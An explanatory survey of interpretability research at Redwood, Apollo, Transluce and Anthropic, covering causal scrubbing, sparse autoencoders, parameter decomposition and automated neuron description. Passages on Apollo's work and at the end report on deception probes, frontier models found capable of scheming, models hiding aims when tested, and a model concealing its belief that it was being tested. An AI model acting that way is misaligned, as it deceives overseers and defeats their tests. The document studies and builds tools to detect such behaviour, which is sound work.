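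They also found that disabling all the name mover heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. The team suspected that this resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Researchers later found similar self-repair in several other models, including one with seven billion parameters. A researcher who ablates a component and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the network wasn't using it.

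Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit by three criteria. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. With everything else replaced by average activations, the 26 heads retained 87% of the preference for the right name. *Completeness* means that the circuit and the full model still match after both lose the same heads. The circuit did well when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when the team searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some where the mismatch was as large as 87% of the original preference. *Minimality* means that every head in the circuit contributes. All of them did, although some contributed as little as 1%.

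Faithfulness alone was a poor guide to a circuit's quality. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, matched the full model more closely than the final circuit did. The cruder circuit did worse only when the team removed heads.

Alexandre Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the circuit and recovered about 50% of the model's preference for the right name. A stricter version, which also specified how the heads receive their information, recovered 22%. Both results varied widely from sentence to sentence. He thought these figures were lower than the original 87% partly because resampling does more damage than averaging, and partly because causal scrubbing tests particular routes between heads. The results lowered his confidence in the explanation, but not enough for him to seriously doubt the paper's main findings.

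The circuit did help the team predict a mistake. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control test that repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the explanation captures something real. It is less persuasive as a reason to pay for interpretability, because the team admitted that anyone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

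### REMIX and the labour of explanation

Redwood tried to speed up the work by recruiting more people. In October 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) invited applications for a research programme in Berkeley. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 participants, most of whom would come in December or January. Working mainly under Redwood staff, they would explain more behaviours of small models and check the explanations with causal scrubbing. Redwood had also built a software library that let participants set up complicated interventions quickly.

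The size of the programme suggests how much labour these explanations took. Causal scrubbing can check a hypothesis automatically, but somebody has to think of it first. The parentheses network had just six attention heads, but its most detailed explanation recovered only 72% of the performance. The circuit in GPT-2 small explains a preference between two names in sentences built from 15 templates. It leaves out the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, although the model could not do the task when the team disabled all the blocks after the first.

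The team had also chosen the task because it looked easy to explain. They called this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A company that wants to know why its model gives bad medical advice can't switch to an easier problem. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much work it would take to explain the behaviours that customers care about.

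A high score on a larger model could also be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that random guessing gives a loss of 10, the model 2.1 and the scrubbed model 2.6. The explanation would recover 94% of the model's performance. But if a far smaller model also achieved a loss of 2.6, the explanation could have missed everything that makes the larger model more capable.

### How false explanations pass

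Redwood's researchers warned from the beginning that a false hypothesis could pass their test, and constructed an example. A model plays a game in which it must guess a bit (0 or 1) that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also answer "I don't know" for no points, so it maximizes its expected score by guessing in the easy rounds and declining in the hard ones.

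Suppose someone proposes that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing can then replace a hard round with any round in which the model should, under this hypothesis, give the same answer. About half the time, the replacement is an easy round in which the model happened to guess the answer that is correct for the hard round. The scrubbed model therefore gets many hard rounds right by luck. Its average score rises from 0.25 points to about 2.6 because the false hypothesis has added information that the model doesn't have.

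In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in artificial programs whose workings they knew exactly. Redwood provided software and computing power for the project. Causal scrubbing did well in one test, on a program that added four digits in a particular order. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss generally rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

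Another program exposed a serious weakness in causal scrubbing. It was meant to add a list of numbers ending in either 1 or −1, but its answer was always 2 too high. The researchers tested the false hypothesis that the program ignored the last number. Scrubbing replaced that number with the last number of another list. In half the cases the replacement was the same and the error stayed at 2. In a quarter of them 1 became −1, which reduced the error to 0. In the remaining quarter −1 became 1, which raised the error to 4. The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the performance.

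Errors can cancel like this only if the original program makes mistakes, as most real networks do. Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at the loss on each example instead of the average, and noted that Redwood had begun to do so. They also pointed out that if a hypothesis treats the whole calculation as a single node, the method can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same results. A Redwood researcher agreed, but replied that a hypothesis specifying the intermediate steps of one sorting algorithm would fail on a network that used another.

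Buck Shlegeris of Redwood answered the broader criticism by recasting causal scrubbing as a way to calculate a strong prediction from a hypothesis. False hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, so passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis, but failing counts against it. He also suggested letting an adversary choose the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. This would catch the error in the addition example. Redwood hadn't worked out how to do this when the adversary describes the network with a graph incompatible with the original one.

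A commenter asked why Redwood compared average losses instead of directly comparing the outputs of the scrubbed and original networks. A Redwood researcher replied that some of a network's behaviour is noise, and that an explanation of why the network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce every random error. The commenter objected that a mechanism with no average effect on the test inputs could have a large effect on new ones. This objection seems strong for safety work, because developers worry most about what a model will do in situations they haven't tested.

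The choice of inputs also affects the results in other ways. In the parentheses experiment, the team used only random strings, leaving out the tricky ones from the network's training. Strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses also tend to pass other tests of balance, which is why a hypothesis with the wrong feature could score 88%. Wang's team had a similar problem in early versions of the GPT-2 work. They replaced activations with averages over sentences that all contained a repeated name. The averages therefore still carried the information that some name was repeated, which made heads that detect repetition look unimportant. The team fixed this by averaging over sentences with three different names.

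In 2022 Redwood's researchers expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of their future interpretability work. A few months later, one of them wrote with regret that "I thought I knew how to interpret the numbers" but had been confused about them. By the time Redwood left the field, its staff no longer knew what a middling score on their main test meant, though this was not the only reason it left.

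### Tests of circuits since 2022

No single test has replaced causal scrubbing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations, which Chan's team had complained about two years earlier. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues developed a general mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The theory gives researchers a common definition of success, but they still have to choose the inputs and interventions for each experiment.

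Some later work improves particular parts of the procedure. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a component with the constant value that least harms the model's performance, so that any remaining harm is due to lost information and not to a badly chosen replacement. The paper reports that this method identifies important components better than earlier methods. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, the documentation of a software project that includes causal scrubbing among its tests, cautions that scores for individual components depend on both the ablation method and the prompts.

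*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the idea of a circuit into formal hypotheses and checks published circuits against them with statistical tests. One circuit, for completing the documentation of computer code, passed the test of minimality, which checks for unnecessary connections. In two of the circuits, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

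*Failure by Interference* studies larger language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, that still make mistakes with balanced parentheses. Many attention heads and neurons in these models make separate predictions, and errors occur when the unreliable components dominate the reliable ones. This mechanism is much messier than the three heads in Redwood's classifier, but strengthening the reliable components substantially improved the models' performance. That improvement is easier to explain to a customer than a percentage of loss recovered.

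The circuit in GPT-2 small remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study when the model fails, partly because other researchers have already described the mechanism in detail. AI agents that do interpretability research might reduce the labour that REMIX required, but the circuit is so well known that it is harder to use for testing them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 described the circuit's main groups of heads and referred to published work on it, which it wrongly credited to Anthropic. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may be remembering it, so a fair test needs a mechanism that nobody has published.

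## Experiments at Apollo Research: decomposing networks and detecting deception

In May 2023, Apollo Research kept its interpretability and behavioural work separate "for now" but planned to combine them in one set of deception tests. A model hiding its aims might behave well whenever it suspects a test. In a recruiting notice, Apollo argued that also looking inside the model would give stronger assurance than behavioural tests alone.

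Apollo's plan to audit frontier models depended on interpretability tools that worked on them. For most of the next two years, its interpretability team worked on the more basic problem of how to break a network into the right parts. Redwood had mostly used attention heads as the parts, but a computation can be spread over several heads, and one head can take part in several computations.

### Training sparse autoencoders on the model's output

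A standard SAE learns to rebuild a layer's activations as accurately as possible, whether or not later layers use the information in them. It can therefore use much of its dictionary for patterns that barely affect what the model does. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's version, ran the rest of the language model, and trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

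An SAE trained "end-to-end" in this way might produce the right predictions by a route through the later layers that the original model never uses. The activations in those layers did differ much more from the original model's than they did with a standard SAE. The team therefore also trained a version that had to match the original model's later activations as well as its final predictions.

The table compares three SAEs in a middle layer of GPT-2 small, whose loss without any SAE was 3.139.

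| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild this layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training matched the standard SAE's performance with 40% as many active features. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably help it. The team found similar results in other layers and in Tinystories-1M, a small model trained on simple stories.

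### The Local Interaction Basis

SAEs assume that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the simpler possibility that a layer represents no more features than it has dimensions. If so, the features would still be hard to see in individual neurons, but a suitable change of axes would reveal them.

Their method finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary and drops those with almost no variation. It then measures how much a small change in each remaining direction affects the next layer. It uses these measurements to rotate the axes so that each one should affect as few features in the next layer as possible, and drops any axis that has no effect. This produces a graph of features and the connections between them. If the method works, the graph has few strong connections and divides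 into recognisable modules.

The method worked fairly well on two small networks, one that does modular addition and one that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It found features that were more relevant to the computation and had fewer interactions than those found by principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing axes. On Tinystories-1M and GPT-2 small, the interactions remained dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

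In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) called the results mostly negative and said it had moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on toy ones. The team had tried to develop a new theory and a new technique together in about nine months, which made it hard to check either separately. It had also kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it worried that publishing would help others build more capable models. Apollo later found that the lack of outside feedback had hurt the work more than it expected.

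### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

The team's next method started from the weights. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) pointed out that finding the features in a layer does not immediately explain how the network computes them. This time the researchers used only toy models, which they designed to test each choice they made.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components that each do one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

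Each requirement rules out a decomposition that would meet the other two but explain little. If the components didn't have to add up to the original weights, they could reproduce the network's outputs without being parts of the network. If they didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as one component. And if an input could use any number of components, every weight could be its own component.

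The team's first test was a toy model of superposition, which squeezes five numbers into two and then tries to recover all five:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of five features, most of which are zero at any given time. W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns, one per feature. Multiplying x by W gives a two-number summary, and multiplying that by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) gives five numbers again. The network then adds b, a list of fixed adjustments, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros.

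After training, the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1 and only the first feature is present, with strength 1. The summary is then the first column. Multiplying it by Wᵀ gives the cosine of the angle between the first column and each of the five, which is 1 for the first itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. If every adjustment in b is −0.31, ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the others. The output therefore identifies the right feature despite the overlap, and longer columns would bring the 0.69 closer to 1.

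If we keep the first column of W and set the other four to zero, the output is still 0.69 followed by four zeros, so the other columns aren't needed for this input. This suggests a decomposition into five components, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, and only one of them is needed for an input with one feature. Each is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, which responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. Standard techniques such as singular value decomposition could not find these five components, because they produce at most two for a matrix with two rows.

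Attribution-based decomposition searches for such components by training. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights. It then runs the network with only the components that contribute most. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network reproduces the original output, with penalties for complexity and for any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

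In the five-feature model, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. Their average cosine similarity to the true columns was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. In a larger model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function. To check the components, the team borrowed an idea from causal scrubbing and switched off half of them at a time. The output hardly changed when they kept the component for the active function, but changed a great deal when they removed it. The separation was imperfect, because some components also partly computed a second function.

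The method needed far too much computing power and memory for a real language model. Every component was as large as the entire network, and in the worst case memory use would grow with the square of the network's size. The method was also sensitive to its settings. The researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep active, and they often needed extensive tuning to get the right answer, which they could recognise only because they already knew how the toy models worked.

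### Probes for deception

Apollo also tried to detect deception without decomposing the network. It tested several techniques, including probes, on different types of deception. It particularly wanted to know whether simple probes would still work in realistic settings, including when a model acts as an agent.

In December 2024, Apollo Research reported, based on preliminary results, that probes could serve as one safeguard among several but were "not reliable enough on their own".

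Even a probe that is usually right can be a poor safeguard on its own when deception is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a model's 100,000 responses are deceptive, and that a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more deception. Such a probe could select responses for a person or another model to examine, but it couldn't certify that a model is honest.

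Probes also depend on their training examples. A model that lies on request may have different activations from one that conceals its aims during a long task, and researchers have few confirmed examples of such concealment. A high score on the easier case, lying on request, would therefore be weak evidence of how well a probe detects the concealment that Apollo cared about most.

When Apollo ended its interpretability work, its behavioural work was much further along. The team had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and found that several frontier models were capable of scheming during a task. Its interpretability researchers had decomposed toy networks and built a deception detector that needed other safeguards alongside it. The combined test suite planned in 2023 was still a long way off.

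### From Apollo to Goodfire

Lee Sharkey, who had led interpretability at Apollo, continued the work on weights at Goodfire with Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), their next paper, addressed both the memory requirements and the need to guess how many components an input uses. Goodfire released it in June 2025, though Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on it at Apollo.

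They reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million weights, but each subcomponent takes only 3,840 numbers to store, 3,072 for its input direction and 768 for its output direction. Subcomponents that work together can later form larger components.

The method trains small helper networks to decide which pieces an input needs. They give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may be weakened by any amount or removed. The altered network must still give the original output, and a separate penalty pushes every g towards zero. A piece should therefore keep a high importance only if weakening or removing it would change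 the output.

On the toy model of superposition, the pieces now matched the true columns almost perfectly in direction and to within about 1% in length. The team also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the five-feature model. The correct decomposition has seven pieces, five for the features and two for the two-dimensional identity matrix. The new method could use up to 20 pieces in each matrix and found the correct seven in total, while the older method failed.

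The new method also contradicted an earlier result. In the network that computes 100 functions, the older method had split the output weights into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function. The new method found 50 pieces that the network always used together, which amounts to one large component. The researchers concluded that the earlier result was wrong, probably because they had chosen a bad value for the number of active components.

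The researchers were unsure at first which answer to expect, although a toy model is useful largely because its results can be checked against a known mechanism. The older method had produced a tidy, plausible decomposition that was probably false, so checking whether the parts make sense to a person is not a strict enough test.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond toy models. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large text dataset, and decomposed all its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to and from activations. The model is a little over half the size of GPT-2 small.

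The main change in the new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was how it damages the network. It searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal or weakening does the most harm, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. Random damage can miss these combinations. For example, if two pieces have opposite effects that cancel out, removing both is harmless, but removing only one changes the output, so neither is really dispensable. Shlegeris had suggested a similar adversarial search for causal scrubbing. When the researchers trained a decomposition without adversarial search, they could find damage that left the model's predictions worse than random.

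VPD also penalizes pieces that many inputs use, because a frequently used piece may be doing two unrelated jobs. The penalty makes it worthwhile to split such a piece in two, even though both halves are rank-one matrices.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) were important for a given token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when the researchers kept different sets of pieces. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

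| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with the less important ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column looks much worse than the losses because a model improves quickly early in training and slowly later. By the same measure, the SAE for GPT-4 recovered 10%, although it replaced only one layer. VPD's result is impressive for a decomposition of almost a whole model, but GPT-4 is so much larger that comparing the two figures doesn't show which method is better.

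Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and a third to words about time, such as "December". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short labels for 10,000 pieces, but the researchers noticed that it had missed the role of some pieces that respond to a token's position in the text.

#### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which are related to SAEs and learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. When they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match each layer's activations, VPD lost less performance for the same number of active parts. This comparison gave VPD an advantage because it had been trained on the model's final output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall lead disappeared. In one test, a set of transcoders raised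 the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

But transcoders trained this way were fragile. Some had learned to rely on the original model's activations as input, and when they instead received the slightly inaccurate output of other transcoders, their loss increased by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement the team tried. Each transcoder replaces part of the model and can learn computations that the original doesn't use. VPD's pieces are parts of the original weights, which leaves less room for this.

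The number of pieces VPD used also depended less on how many the researchers allowed. A larger SAE or transcoder tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so its feature count partly reflects the size of its dictionary. The team varied VPD's capacity eightfold, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time (counted slightly differently from the figure above). This is some of the best evidence that the pieces reflect the network's own structure.

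#### Attention and brackets

Previous methods had struggled to decompose attention layers. In this model, one head in the second layer attends mainly to the previous token, and a researcher looking for a circuit would probably label it a "previous token head". VPD instead found one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights that together produce this behaviour across several heads. When the researchers removed the interaction between the two pieces, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. A diagram built from whole heads, like Redwood's for GPT-2 small, would have divided this one mechanism among several heads.

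The team also studied how the model closes brackets. After an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from the original model reduced this to 0.046, with much of the probability moving to other closing symbols. The two pieces therefore seem important for choosing the right kind of bracket.

A graph of just 14 pieces could make the same prediction when everything else was off, so it looked like a complete circuit. But it failed entirely when an adversary could switch other pieces back on. A graph that the team had optimised against an adversary, for a slightly shorter version of the text, contained 162 pieces. The researchers think this casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods, according to a narration of their announcement by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). That seems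 a reasonable worry, because most of those circuits have never been tested against an adversary.

### What the method can do, and its cost

The researchers used the decomposition to edit the language model by hand. They found a piece that becomes active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o", forming a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

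The team also made the same change with ordinary training, using a LoRA (a small add-on to the model's weights). With 10 examples, the LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a task that seemed easy for their method.

However, the LoRA's training examples came from places where the decomposition had marked the emoticon piece as important. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to collect examples another way. The researchers suggest that editing weights directly may be most useful when labelled examples are scarce, or when users want to know what an edit does. Either advantage could matter to a customer, but this experiment doesn't show that it would be worth the price.

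The method requires a lot of computation. The decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens, roughly a quarter as many as the language model itself, counting repeated text each time. Every training step also involved several adversarial updates and a helper network that estimated the importance of each piece. The helper's published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Applying the method to a new model also takes skilled labour, because researchers usually have to tune several settings, especially the learning rates and the penalty on importance.

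The decomposition can still fail under attack. After 20 steps of searching for damaging changes, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would never line up in normal use. But the researchers don't yet know how much robustness they need to safely combine explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole model.

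Even for a single prediction, their graphs give only a partial explanation. They show which pieces influence one another but not how the pieces interact inside the neurons, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. The team has only begun to study these interactions.

The announcement, as narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular), calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The paper is more cautious and says larger models are expected to expose new problems and require further improvements. So far, the method has been used to explain how a very small model handles brackets, pronouns and a few grammatical patterns. None of these experiments tested for deception, the reason Apollo began this research.

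Braun's team suggested in a 2025 paper that training networks to be easier to decompose could be an alternative to improving their method. Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on that paper at Apollo, has since studied transformers in which most weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) found that only 12% to 31% of the weights in such a model have a single short description of what they do.

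## Tools and investigations at Transluce: from neuron descriptions to observed behaviour

Redwood and Apollo needed a lot of skilled labour to explain small parts of small networks. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce in 2024 on the idea that AI could do most of this work. In their founding letter, they proposed training AI agents to study a model's training data, internal representations and behaviour, and explain them to people.

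The founders also argued that AI companies shouldn't be the main judges of their own products' safety, because they have a commercial interest in the result. Transluce therefore planned to publish its tools, let outsiders check them on models with public weights, and then take them to frontier labs and governments. A commenter on the letter warned that a developer can keep adjusting its model until it passes a public test, whereas an evaluator who runs the test as a service knows how many attempts the developer made.

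### Describing every neuron

At its launch, Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for each neuron:

1. Run Llama on a large collection of chats and web pages, and collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.
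2. Show 10 to 20 of these excerpts to a second model, the explainer, with the most active words highlighted, and ask for a description. Repeat this 25 times with different selections.
3. Give each description to a third model, the simulator, along with excerpts that the explainer hasn't seen. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations and keep the description that gives the best match.

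Activations in this model can be positive or negative, so each neuron gets two descriptions. One neuron, for example, activates positively on phrases such as "east coast" and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

The score is the correlation between the simulator's predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here i runs over the tokens, and p̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means the description is useless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 4 and 4. Using the description, the simulator has picked out the right token but also a wrong one, and the score is 0.58.

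Most of the test excerpts activate the neuron strongly, but a fifth are random. A vague description leads the simulator to predict activity in the random excerpts too, which lowers the score.

Repeated attempts matter because any single description may be poor. One neuron responds to pieces of words such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". The explainer's guesses included technical information, which scored 0.01, stability or reliability, which scored 0.08, and certain capital letters, which scored 0.28. Another guess listed the word pieces and scored 0.86. The team also trained the explainer on the best descriptions from earlier rounds. An explainer without this training needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's results from 50.

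#### Comparison with a person

Choi and colleagues compared the descriptions with human-written ones for 100 random neurons. Four people wrote descriptions for a few neurons, and the highest scorer, a study author, then described all 100. This person could see the simulator's score and revise each description.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the automated description scored higher |
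|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on automated descriptions | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Larger model without that training | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second simulator is an important check because the first might have learned to favour the explainer's style. The automated descriptions kept their lead, but it shrank. However, the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron and the person made about three, so the comparison doesn't show that the explainer understands neurons better than a person does.

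The difference in cost is much clearer. The person took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing just one side of every neuron in Llama would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Transluce described both sides for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Redwood's REMIX, which recruited dozens of people to try to speed up interpretability, could not have covered a model this way.

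These descriptions explain neurons only partly. Even with a correlation of 0.61, the predictions account for only about 37% (0.61²) of the variation in a neuron's activations on the test excerpts. The descriptions also cover mainly the strongest activations, while some behaviours depend on weaker ones. And they list what activates a neuron but not how Llama uses it, which Redwood tried to explain with circuits and Apollo with decompositions.

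### Monitor and the larger number

Monitor, an interface that Transluce released on the same day, uses the descriptions. When a user asks Llama a question, Monitor lists neurons relevant to the answer and groups those with related descriptions. The user can then strengthen or switch off a whole group and ask again.

Transluce's best-known example was the question of whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, which many language models got wrong at the time. Llama chose 9.11. Monitor found groups of neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Either association could mislead a model, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When neurons from these groups were switched off, Llama correctly chose 9.8.

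A user reported a similar repair in a comment on the Transluce founding letter. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no rs. Monitor showed neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two. The user had tried for some time to fix letter-counting errors with a sparse autoencoder.

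Both repairs took an ordinary user a few steps and no programming, which is a real advance on building a circuit by hand. But one corrected answer is weak evidence about the cause of an error. The first question has only two possible answers, so almost any disturbance might flip the result. To show that the Bible neurons in particular cause the error, an experimenter would need to test many pairs of numbers and, as a control, switch off the same number of unrelated neurons.

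The labels may also mislead. Choi and colleagues noticed "Bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggested superposition as a possible reason. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to Llama's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron would look unrelated in a list, and Transluce's description of it doesn't mention John.

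So a neuron that Monitor labels "Bible verses" may contribute something else to the answer to a question about decimals. Adding a second description, of the neuron's effect on the output, seems an obvious improvement. Shone and Dunlap, who are affiliated with Anthropic, used both kinds of information in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neuron descriptions would therefore add little to detection for a customer who already has labelled examples, but they could be useful to someone who has none.

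### Docent

Docent, Transluce's tool for studying AI agents, analyses transcripts instead of neurons. As an agent works through the many steps of a task, its transcript records what it writes, which commands it runs and what they return. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can produce more transcripts than anyone has time to read, so Docent uses language models to search them for behaviour the user describes and to group similar cases.

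In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce investigated why a newer OpenAI model appeared worse than its predecessor. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out complex tasks by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on the official leaderboard, although both used the same supporting software. Transluce reran the benchmark and found a gap of 11.4 points.

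Docent compared failed runs by one model with successful runs by the other on the same task. In less than an hour, it identified timeouts as a probable cause. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. The newer model tended to start slow jobs, such as training a network or installing large software packages, and the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points.

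The 7-point lead is somewhat uncertain because leaving out the runs that hit the time limit also leaves out many of the longest tasks. With more time, the newer model might do well on those tasks, or it might only take longer to fail. Repeating the benchmark with a longer limit would show which. The finding is still useful to anyone choosing between the two models, since it suggests that the ranking depends partly on how long they are willing to wait.

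OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of either model, so Transluce could not have examined their activations, and it didn't need to. This makes Docent awkward evidence for an interpretability market, because Transluce's most widely used product explains why a model failed using only the model's behaviour.

### Models trained to explain other models

Transluce's later work on internals goes beyond describing single neurons. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's behaviour. Each decoder first turns the other model's activations into a short list of human-readable concepts, then uses the list to answer. If the list leaves out something that affects the other model's behaviour, the answer is likely to be wrong, so training favours concepts that help predict behaviour. Apollo had trained its end-to-end sparse autoencoders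 with a similar aim.

Huang and colleagues found that more training made the decoders more accurate and easier to interpret. The decoders could also reveal what a model hid or failed to report, including secret hints, concepts implanted by the researchers, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Implanted concepts make a good test because the researchers know the right answer. But they may be easier to find than an aim that a model acquired by accident, so success with them doesn't guarantee success in a real investigation.

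Anthropic has developed a similar tool with a different training target. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to try to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training doesn't directly reward truthful or readable explanations, but the team found that the explanations became more informative as training went on. A pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the method and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

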